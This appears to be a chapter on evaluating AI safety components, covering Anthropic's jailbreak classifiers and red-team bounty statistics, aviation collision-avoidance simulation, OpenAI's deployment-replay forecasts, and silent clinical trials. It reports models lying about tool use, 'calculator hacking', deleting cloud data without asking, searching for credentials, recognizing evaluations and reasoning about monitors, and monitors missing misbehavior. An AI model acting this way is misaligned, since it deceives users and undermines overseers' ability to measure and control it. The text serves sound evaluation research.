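Testers who need more cases can write them or have a language model do it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used synthetic cases for both training and testing. At Anthropic, they studied jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a chatbot that get past its safeguards. They began with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the chatbot may and may not help with. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, permit high-school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model generated harmful and harmless conversations from these rules, and the researchers trained classifiers on them.

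The researchers assembled jailbreak attempts aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. To keep only dangerous attempts, they discarded any that failed to get a harmful answer even from a model with no safety training. They also held out 5,681 attempts that used methods absent from the training data. Claude's safety training stopped 14% of these, and adding the classifiers raised that figure to over 95%.

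That is a large improvement, but the effective sample is smaller than the 5,681 attempts because they all concern the same ten questions. The paper's error bars treat the attempts as independent. If results on the same question had a correlation of only 0.1, the effective sample size would be about 98.

### A two-stage classifier for a chatbot

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues described a successor to this system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026). They warn that developers who rely only on synthetic tests can end up fitting the classifier to a limited set of cases, so they also paid people to attack it. Anthropic used the new system to guard its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

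The first stage is a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the numbers the chatbot's network computes while generating an answer. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. Because the chatbot has already computed these numbers, the probe needs almost no extra computation and can check every exchange continuously.

If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate language model, which Anthropic trained for the task from Claude Haiku 4.5. This second model reads the request and answer together and produces its own score. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the second model's at 0.45, and stops the answer if the result is too high.

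As with Claude Code's two-step classifier, the first stage can tolerate false alarms but not many misses, because the second stage checks only the exchanges that the probe escalates. If the probe escalated 95% of dangerous exchanges and the second stage stopped 95% of those, the system's recall would be about 90%.

While developing the design, the researchers compared classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. Such comparisons are quick, but recorded attacks cannot adapt to a new classifier. The researchers also chose the best weights for each pair of classifiers using the same exchanges they scored the pair on, which tends to inflate the score. The effect was probably small when the probe was paired with the Haiku model, since equal weights did nearly as well.

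### What the two evaluations measured

Anthropic ran the finished system in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%, which would have ended in refusals. The system needed about 40 times less computation than an earlier version that ran a Haiku-sized model on every exchange.

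These figures measure cost and burden on users. Anthropic's announcement describes 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. The two rates are close if dangerous requests are much rarer than flagged requests. Neither measures how many dangerous requests the system missed.

The red-teaming tested effectiveness. Anthropic offered up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most of the dangerous questions in an area. Testers received eight target questions, and a language model graded the answers they got against a checklist based on what an unguarded model would reveal. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it produced answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of the unguarded model. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts,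 the testers found one such vulnerability, and nobody got answers to all eight questions at that level of detail.

Both evaluations concern the same system, whereas the headline results in 2025 came from two different ones. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and nobody found a universal jailbreak in an estimated 4,720 hours. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have released it. The researchers then built a much less intrusive version that covered only chemical weapons, and tested it with the synthetic attempts described above. That version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but it was not the version the 405 people had attacked.

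Evaluators need to measure a component's recall again after an update that greatly reduces its alarms, since a component can also raise fewer alarms by missing more of what it should catch. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that reduced by about 85% the number of times Fable 5 handed a biology question to a less capable model.

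### Why the older system has two refusal rates

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems. The "last generation" has one classifier for requests and another for answers. The exchange classifier reads the request and answer together. The two-stage cascade puts a smaller language model in front of a larger one, and the production-grade system replaces the smaller model with the probe. The table shows exact 95% binomial intervals calculated from the published counts.

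| System | Computation (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | 95% interval | Refusals in production |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 21 | 0.036% |
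| Production-grade | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.13 to 28 | 0.050% |

The paper reports a refusal rate of 0.073% for the last generation, but it also compares the new system with the 0.38% from 2025. The two figures measure different things for different classifiers. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals on a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or 19 extra refusals, for the system that covered chemical weapons. The 0.073% is the refusal rate in the first week after deployment for a later implementation that covered all four kinds of weapon.

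The thresholds also differed, which probably explains much of the gap. Sharma and colleagues allowed up to 0.5% extra false positives on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, while Cunningham and colleagues set the later system to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The unit of counting may explain some of the gap too, because a conversation can contain several queries, any of which could be refused.

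The apparent improvement depends heavily on the baseline. The fall in the refusal rate to 0.05% is 87% from a baseline of 0.38%, the figure in Anthropic's announcement, but 32% from a baseline of 0.073%. The production-grade system refuses slightly more than the exchange classifier or the two-stage cascade. Its clearest operational advantage is that it uses about an eighth of the cascade's computation.

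Even within the table, the refusal rates are only loosely comparable. The accompanying chart labels them all as first-week figures, while the text gives the newest system's 0.05% as the rate for its month in shadow mode. Readers can also confuse the systems, because the conference abstract for *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports the two-stage cascade's results, a refusal rate of 0.036% and more than 560,000 red-teaming queries.

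### Comparing one discovery with thirteen

The production-grade system has the lowest discovery rate, with one discovery in 198,000 attempts (5.1 per million), compared with 13 in 695,000 (18.7 per million) for the last generation. But these counts are compatible with true rates of 0.13 to 28 per million for the production-grade system and 10 to 32 per million for the last generation, and the two ranges overlap between 10 and 28.

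Two intervals can overlap even when there is strong evidence of a difference, so comparing the counts directly is better. Testers found 14 vulnerabilities across the two systems and made 22% of their attempts on the newer one. If attempts on both systems succeeded at the same rate, the newer one would account for no more than one of the 14 about 15% of the time. This is weak evidence in favor of the newer system.

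More testing would have helped. If the newer system had also faced 695,000 attempts and testers had kept finding vulnerabilities at the same rate, they would have found three or four. If the two systems were equally good, a split of 13 to 4, or one more favorable to the newer system, would occur only about 2% of the time.

The campaigns also differed in ways that a larger count would not correct. For the two newest systems, Anthropic gave testers sample questions with their grading checklists, replaced four of the eight target questions, and shifted the rewards toward attacks that worked on more questions. The samples may have made discoveries easier, while the new rewards gave people less reason to submit attacks that worked on only six or seven questions. The systems also guarded different versions of Claude. A fair comparison would have the same pool of testers attack both systems during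 the same period, under the same rules.

Discovery time adds little evidence here. The only vulnerability found in the newest system took 30 hours to discover, which Cunningham and colleagues report was the longest minimum discovery time of the four systems. But the minimum of 13 discovery times will usually be lower than a single discovery time, even if each vulnerability is equally hard to find.

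### Why discoveries per attempt do not give the chance of failure

One discovery in 198,000 red-teaming attempts is a success rate of 0.0005%, but this is not the safety component's miss rate, because the attempts are not a random sample of dangerous requests and successes are not separate events.

Many attempts to get past safeguards are not dangerous. Sharma and colleagues gave a random sample of prompts from their 2025 campaign to a model with no safety training. Only about 16% produced a harmful answer, because testers had often changed the meaning of a question while trying to disguise it. With ordinary safety training the figure was 14%, and with both classifiers it was 0.5%. The classifiers therefore appear to let through 0.5% of all attempts, but about 3% of those capable of doing harm.

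Someone searching for a way past a classifier may fail thousands of times, but once a method works, they can use it repeatedly and share it. The classifier's chance of failure then depends on who has the method and how often they use it. The 198,000 attempts measure the effort of searching, and testers averaged about one every 32 seconds. An automated search could make millions of attempts and find far more methods, even with a much lower success rate per attempt.

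Hours of work are a somewhat better unit. If real attackers spent 20,000 hours and were as productive as Anthropic's testers, they would find between 11 and 12 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. This estimate is based on one discovery, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 64. The testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours, which by the rule of three supports a rate below one per 580 hours of similar work. Both calculations assume a steady rate of discovery, but testers learn as they go.

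A test outside deployment can mislead if the testers do less work than real attackers would. The bounty program found no jailbreak of the two-stage cascade that produced answers to all the target questions as detailed as an unguarded model's. But expert red-teamers outside the program found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A test with only paid volunteers would therefore have misled evaluators about a more determined attacker. Before testing, evaluators should decide which attackers concern them and recruit testers with comparable skills and tools.

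Discoveries also vary in seriousness, but an attack that extracts answers to six questions counts the same in the table as one that extracts all eight. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks with four criteria: how much an attack lets someone do beyond what existing tools allow, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could obtain it. One discovery that scores highly on all four could matter more than a dozen minor ones.

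The grading can be the weakest part of a red-team test. In the 2025 campaign, the highest-scoring attacks mostly earned points from the automatic grader without producing very useful answers. One apparent universal jailbreak was caused by a programming fault that let testers receive up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this against the classifier, but users would still have received the text. A test of the classifier alone would have missed the fault, so red-teamers need to attack the complete system.

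Red-teaming is often most useful for finding vulnerabilities that developers can study and repair. The number found is evidence only of how much effort a particular group of people needed to find them. To estimate harm from this, evaluators would also need to know how many real attackers there are, how hard they try and whether they share what they find.

### Estimating collision risk by simulation

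Aviation engineers have a better idea of what dangerous situations look like, because pilots do not try to collide. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) reviews two systems that act as a last defense after flight planning and air traffic control. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) has been widely used since the mid-1990s. It projects the paths of nearby aircraft and, if they look likely to collide, advises the pilot to climb, descend or change vertical speed. Its successor, ACAS X, chooses among such maneuvers using a table that engineers computed in advance by weighing the risk of collision against unnecessary alerts.

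Jet airliners now collide in midair about once in 650 million flight hours. They fly about 75 million hours a year, so they collide about once every nine years. No developer could wait for enough collisions to compare two designs.

Engineers therefore count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision. The main measure of effectiveness is the risk ratio:

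risk ratio = probability of a near-collision with the system ÷ probability of a near-collision without it

A risk ratio of 0 means the system prevents every near-collision, and 1 means it makes no difference. Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS reduced the risk by a factor of about 8 (a risk ratio of 0.125) when one aircraft had it, and about 62 (a risk ratio of 0.016) when both had it and their pilots responded.

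The risk ratio includes harm that the component causes, which recall leaves out. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023), a study of pilots avoiding aircraft they can see, divides near-collisions into "unresolved" ones, which would have happened anyway, and "induced" ones, which the avoiding maneuver created. Suppose 1,000 simulated encounters end in near-collisions without any system. If the system fails to resolve 100 of them and creates 25 new ones, its risk ratio is 0.125. A calculation based only on the original 1,000 encounters would give 0.100 because it would omit the 25 new near-collisions.

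### How an encounter model works

To estimate the two probabilities, engineers need simulated aircraft that behave like real ones. They search radar records for pairs of aircraft that came close to each other and extract variables such as altitude, speed and rate of climb. They then fit a statistical model that preserves the relationships between these variables, such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster.

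Many of these encounter models have two parts. The first generates a starting position and motion for each aircraft, and the second advances them moment by moment. Engineers can then run the same encounter with the collision avoidance system off and on to see how the system changes the outcome, which nobody can observe in real flight.

If the recorded aircraft already had a safety system, the data can make flying without one look safer than it was. *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022), by the European air traffic organization EUROCONTROL, evaluated the version of ACAS X for large aircraft, using an encounter model based on more than 12 million flight hours of radar data. Some of the recorded pilots had been responding to advice from TCAS, so the modelers removed the effect of that advice wherever an aircraft had transmitted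 a record of it.

The resulting encounters were equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours, or 400 years of today's worldwide jet traffic. ACAS X improved safety over TCAS by 16% to 24% when pilots followed its advice, and by about 47% when one pilot did not. It also issued about 60% fewer advisories. TCAS did slightly better in one altitude band when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system, which the overall figure would not have shown.

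### Importance sampling

Even in simulation, engineers can waste most of their effort on uneventful encounters. Importance sampling means generating dangerous encounters more often than they would really occur and then correcting for having done so. Each result receives a weight:

weight = probability of the encounter in the model ÷ probability with which engineers sampled it

Suppose that one encounter in 10,000 is "risky", meaning that both aircraft are converging at the same altitude. Suppose also that, without a collision-avoidance system, 20% of risky encounters end in a near-collision and no other encounters do. The probability of a near-collision is then 0.0001 × 0.2, or 2 in 100,000. If engineers simulate 100,000 encounters at random, they can expect two near-collisions, which is far too few for a reliable estimate.

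They could instead make half of the 100,000 encounters risky. About 10,000 of these would end in near-collisions, and each would have a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.0002. The weighted count is 10,000 × 0.0002 = 2, which gives the correct probability of 2 in 100,000. The standard error is about 1% of the estimate, compared with about 70% for random sampling. If switching on the system reduces the 10,000 near-collisions to 1,250, the weighted count falls to 0.25 and the risk ratio is 0.25 ÷ 2 = 0.125.

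The method depends on knowing which encounters are dangerous. Each ordinary encounter here has a weight of about 0.9999 ÷ 0.5, or 2. If just one ended in a near-collision, it would add as much to the weighted count as all 10,000 near-collisions in risky encounters, doubling the estimate. If such encounters were too rare to appear among the 50,000 ordinary ones, the engineers would report a precise estimate that was badly wrong.

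The same correction can make a classifier's test results more accurate if evaluators know how common each kind of danger is. In the example of the 40 incidents, a company that knew leaks made up 70% of dangerous actions could calculate 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 30% to get the true recall of 48%. The company might estimate those proportions from audits for accidents, but it has no equivalent of radar records for deliberate misuse. Because attackers adapt, weights based on last year's attacks could also make the estimate worse.

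Testers can also use simulation to search for failures without estimating how often they occur. In adaptive stress testing, a learning program varies the encounters to find the most likely ways the system could fail. Katz and colleagues note that researchers developed the method partly on aircraft collision avoidance and have since applied it to self-driving cars and language models. Like red-teaming, it gives designers specific failures to repair. The number of failures it finds depends on how long the search runs.

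### What simulation leaves out and flight tests add

A simulated pilot follows rules that its programmers chose, so a simulation tests only the pilot behavior that somebody thought to include. TCAS selects maneuvers on the assumption that the pilot will respond after five seconds. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instructions instead of the conflicting advice from TCAS. EUROCONTROL's simulations of ACAS X included pilots who do not respond, and its evaluation criteria covered a subset of encounters resembling Überlingen. EUROCONTROL also recommended monitoring ACAS X in service, partly to find risks that were absent from the simulated encounters.

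Experience with TCAS supports that advice. Version 7.0 became mandatory in Europe in 2000. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a briefing for pilots, lists the safety problems that led to version 7.1. When instructed to adjust their vertical speed, some pilots unintentionally changed it in the wrong direction. The logic for reversing an earlier instruction was also faulty.

Flight tests serve a different purpose from the simulations. During the development of ACAS X for large aircraft, the team flew 279 scripted encounters to check the simulation against real aircraft, find faults in the system and learn what pilots thought of the alerts. Even 279 independent tests without a failure could only have supported a claim that the failure rate was below about 1%, and these flights left out the most dangerous geometries because the aircraft had to stay safely separated. Katz and colleagues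 explain that such flights are not meant to demonstrate the required level of safety.

Airline pilots then flew with ACAS X for nine months across the United States, in unscripted encounters. The flights mainly tested whether the alerts were acceptable in ordinary operations. They led to changes in the alerts that warn pilots of nearby traffic and in the software that tracks other aircraft. A similar earlier program for TCAS had found problems with detecting aircraft and led its designers to raise the altitude below which certain alerts are switched off. Pilots who receive too many unnecessary warnings may stop trusting the system, and it will then protect them less than its risk ratio in simulation suggests.

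## Replaying recorded use before release

Replay means running a component or model on recorded inputs from past use. Unlike prepared test cases, these records contain harmless and dangerous cases in roughly the proportions found in deployment. Mistakes during replay hurt nobody, because the outputs go to evaluators instead of users. The company with the action classifier could replay last month's agent logs through it to see which actions it would have flagged.

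### Replaying inputs through a detector or a new model

A detector is easier to test by replay because it only classifies actions that others have taken. The agents in the logs acted without the detector, so its output on each action is the same as it would have been at the time, provided that the logs contain all of its inputs. For Claude Code's classifier, those inputs include the user's messages, so a log of commands alone would not be enough.

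Even then, the replay is exact only up to the first action the classifier would have blocked. Suppose an agent took 40 actions in a session and the classifier flags the 12th. If the classifier had been running, the agent would have stopped or tried something else, so the remaining 28 actions might never have happened. The company should therefore count the sessions with at least one flag as well as the total number of flags. It cannot learn from the logs what the agent would have tried instead.

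With a new chatbot, this problem arises at every answer, because the users in the records were replying to the old model. If the new model refuses a request that the old one granted, the user's next recorded message, perhaps thanking the chatbot for its help, no longer makes sense. Evaluators can avoid this by cutting off a conversation after one of the user's messages and having the new model generate only the next answer. This shows how the new model responds to real situations, but not how the conversation would have continued.

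### How OpenAI forecast misbehavior

At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), turned this kind of replay into a forecasting method with five steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that point.
2. Generate the next answer with the new model, in conditions as close as possible to real use.
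3. Search the new answers for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has been tracking.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehavior, grade the answers, and freeze the resulting rates as forecasts.
5. After release, grade a sample of real answers in the same way and compare the rates with the forecasts.

The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others concerned dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search. GPT-5 graded the answers. The sample excluded business customers, API traffic, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the forecasts apply best to the remaining traffic.

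The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were "outcome-blinded", a slightly weaker standard than forecasting before release. The researchers registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Nobody could have adjusted the forecasts to fit the results, but the final ones came too late to inform the release decision. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were entirely retrospective.

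### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a test set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For harmful-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with smaller changes, replay was correct in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

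The gap of 92% to 54% depends heavily on one category. Three of the six failures of Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test could only forecast no change. Without extremism, replay would score 9 out of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7. Evaluators also can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, so they can't tell which forecasts belong to the group where replay does best.

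Forecasting a behavior's rate is harder than forecasting whether it will rise or fall. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the three releases, so if a behavior occurs 10 times per 100,000 answers, a typical forecast would be about 6.7 or 15. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 answers.

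| Misbehavior | Observed, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Observed, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. A forecast that assumed GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have been off by a factor of only 3.2.

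That assumption, the "previous-rate baseline", turned out to be hard to beat. The researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed result:

penalty = −[r × ln(p) + (1 − r) × ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the forecast rate and r is the observed rate. Replay had the lower penalty in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher, so the study gives no evidence that replay is better overall (p-value 0.66). The formula penalizes large errors on common behaviors most. Three categories account for most of the net result. Replay did much worse on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and much better on lying about tools.

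Replay beat the baseline in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. If a new model behaves much like the old one, last month's rates are a good forecast, and replay mainly adds errors. Replay also had a lower average penalty than rates estimated from Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues do not treat that result as confirmatory because they corrected mistakes in their data after seeing the outcomes.

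Replaying both models and comparing the results can correctly predict whether a rate will rise or fall, even when the predicted rates are wrong. For hate, the replayed rate rose from 14.3 with GPT-5.2 to 25.1 with GPT-5.4, while the real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0. A company comparing two versions of a component should likewise replay both on the same records, instead of comparing a replay of the new version with live results from the old one.

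### Separating two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the test environment differs from real use, or because users bring different conversations to the new model. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers could separate these causes by replaying the model's own conversations through it. The model and the conversations were then the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the environment or from chance.

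Suppose, with invented numbers, that the forecast from old conversations is 10 per 100,000, the replay of the new model's own conversations gives 20, and the real rate is 60. The forecast is too low by a factor of 6, which is a factor of 2 from the change in conversations times a factor of 3 from the environment. The two effects can also partly cancel each other out.

The test environment caused most of the largest errors in the study. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main fault was that they generated answers with different software from what serves ChatGPT, and they have since corrected this. This is encouraging because engineers can repair a test environment but have little control over what users ask.

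More recent records may also help, because for a typical category, the rate of misbehavior varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. But changes in what users asked explain only part of that variation, because OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during those weeks.

Improving the replay can make earlier forecasts impossible to check. In its July 2026 system card (a published safety report) for GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it could not fairly validate its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation so much. Evaluators can avoid this by keeping a working copy of the old setup until they have compared its forecasts with the outcomes.

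### Simulating the tools that agents use

Replay is harder for agents, which may call tools hundreds of times in one task to read files, run programs or contact other services. The files may have changed since the original task, and an untested model with access to live systems could cause the damage that evaluators want to forecast.

Williams and colleagues addressed this by having a second language model play the part of the tools. They tested it on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's programming agent. When the new model issued a command, the simulator wrote a plausible response, with four aids:

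- the original record, so that an identical command could get an identical result, including any temporary failure;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could safely run commands;
- a database of past commands and responses;
- read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the researchers showed another model, acting as a judge, a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four aids, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This result shows only that this judge could not tell them apart. In later tests, a newer judge chose the simulated version 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

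Replays of agents' work have also agreed with live results at least once. Before GPT-5.6 Sol's release, replay indicated that the model would take actions that were seriously unwanted, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' use of the model.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported a replay of 54,218 Codex tasks through both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, a reduction of 53%. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 70%. Although Astra received fewer flags overall, it received more than Sol for searching for credentials.

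### Whether models recognize a replay as a test

A model may behave better than it would in real use if it recognizes that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured this awareness by giving GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asking whether each came from real use or an evaluation. They also searched its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for statements that it was being tested and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone would grade or monitor it.

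| Source of the records | Classified as a test | Metagaming in the reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Ordinary evaluations | 98.9–100% | 0.84–76% |

Ordinary evaluations have features that let a model recognize them as tests, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". A replayed conversation has few of these because a user wrote it for a real purpose. The 5% of real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork, and the replay contains these kinds of conversation too.

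More recent results with agents are less reassuring. In the replayed Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original records. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Awareness is therefore less likely to explain Astra's better result, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

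### Replay with public conversations

Outside evaluators rarely have access to a developer's private records, so the OpenAI researchers repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which people had agreed to make public in 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with OpenAI's recent records to 2.44 with WildChat. In 63.9% of comparisons, replaying WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing.

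Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that the method worked much less well for the six categories of misbehavior connected with agents' work, where errors were about 37 times larger than in the others. WildChat contains few agent tasks, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages. Outside evaluators also seldom see a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misalignment categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

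Public records allow outsiders to compare developers. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies. Eleven of those models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two rankings were almost the same. The researchers are unsure why. Both methods may detect a general tendency to behave safely, or Petri's overall scores may depend mostly on ordinary failures rather than the high-stakes ones it targets.

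### What replay is likely to miss

Rare failures are unlikely to appear in a replay of any practical size. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has a 9.5% chance of containing at least one example. Evaluators would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance, and the grader would still have to recognize the failure. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and it continues to use red-teaming and other targeted tests for rare dangers.

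Finding a new kind of misbehavior takes more examples than measuring a known one. The audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new, but it could rule out only behaviors more common than about one in 35,000. Even that figure assumes the audit finds every kind of misbehavior that occurs at least ten times in the sample. The only evidence of the audit's sensitivity is one retrospective test, in which it found calculator hacking in simulated conversations with GPT-5.1, the model in which that behavior first appeared. Old conversations can therefore reveal new behavior in a new model, because the model writes new answers to them.

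Recorded logs cannot show new user behavior. If a new model can control a web browser and the old one could not, the logs contain no requests to book flights or move money. For the company with the action classifier, last month's logs contain nothing from a team that starts using agents next month, and no attacks by people who have studied what the classifier blocks.

Grading errors are easy to overlook because the same grader usually produces both the forecast and the result. Suppose that 40 of every 100,000 answers are deceptive and the grader catches half of them in both the replay and real use. The forecast and the result will both be 20, so the forecast will look perfect. Evaluators need to check the grader separately, for example by having people review a sample of answers that includes some the grader did not flag.

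This matters for the comparison between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor judged misbehavior partly from the models' chains of thought, and OpenAI found in other tests that Astra's reasoning contains less evidence of misbehavior than Sol's. Some of the drop from 73 flags to 34 could therefore be due to misbehavior the monitor missed. The problem is smaller for openly destructive actions, which a monitor can often recognize without reading the reasoning.

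### Simulating care pathways in medicine

Replaying patients' records through a clinical alert shows which patients it would have flagged, but not whether they would have received better care. Suppose that 10 patients on a ward deteriorate each day, and an alert flags 30 patients, including 8 of those 10. If nurses have time to check only 20 of the 30, chosen at random, they will reach about 5 of the 8 deteriorating patients. If they act on 80% of the alerts they check, about 4 of the 10 deteriorating patients will benefit.

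Medical researchers can include these constraints by simulating the care pathway, the steps from a patient's arrival to treatment or discharge. They specify how often patients arrive, how long each step takes, how many beds and staff are available, and how often clinicians follow the system's advice. They then run the simulation with and without the system and compare outcomes such as deaths, waiting times or costs. They estimate the inputs from earlier studies, hospital records or clinicians' experience, so the results depend on assumptions that a replay of records alone does not need.

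Few developers have used the method. *In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), a review based on a May 2023 search, found at least 886 studies of systems that advise clinicians. Fewer than 3% of them simulated the care pathway. Of the 21 simulation studies in the review, 19 measured outcomes for patients. Five included assumptions about clinicians, such as how likely they were to see and follow an alert, but none measured effects on clinicians, such as burnout.

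## Running the component silently alongside live operation

A component can do well in replay and still fail on live inputs, because records are usually complete by the time anyone replays them. In live use, a blood test result may arrive an hour after an alert needed it, or a message may be too long for a classifier to read. Shadow mode exposes these problems without letting the component's mistakes affect anyone. Medical researchers call it a silent trial. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, recommend silent trials for choosing a system's thresholds and for checking how well it performs in a particular hospital and fits into the staff's work.

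### How to set up a silent run

The company with the action classifier could proceed as follows, keeping its existing safeguards on throughout:

1. Freeze the classifier's version, instructions and threshold.
2. Write down the results that would justify letting it act, and name the person who will decide.
3. Connect it at the point where it will eventually allow or block actions, and send its answers to a log that users and agents cannot read.
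4. Send the text of some known dangerous actions through the same connection, without executing them, to confirm that the flags reach the log.
5. Record every action, including any that the classifier failed to judge.
6. Find out later which of the flagged actions were really dangerous.
7. Compare the results with the written criteria.

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber handles the first step. Uber's guardrail is a language model that uses a written policy for each agent to check whether customers' requests and the agent's replies fit the agent's purpose. To change a policy that is running in shadow mode or in force, engineers edit a copy, which has to pass the offline tests. The version that passes then goes unchanged through shadow mode, a limited period of enforcement and full use, so the shadow results still apply to the policy being enforced.

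The log should include the classifier's score and decision for each action, so that the company can later calculate the flag rate at other thresholds. It should also include actions the classifier never judged. At Uber, 2.1% of production prompts exceed the guardrail's length limit, and the system rejects them before they reach the model. A company that logged only completed checks would miss unchecked actions like these, and might not have decided whether they should wait, go ahead or fail.

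Missing data can greatly reduce coverage. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that hundreds of American hospitals use to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The developer advises hospitals to disregard the model's scores during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet. Some patients met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and so had no usable score, and the researchers excluded them from the recall calculation. At the University of Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. A threshold that caught 60% of the other cases would have caught only about 42% of all cases.

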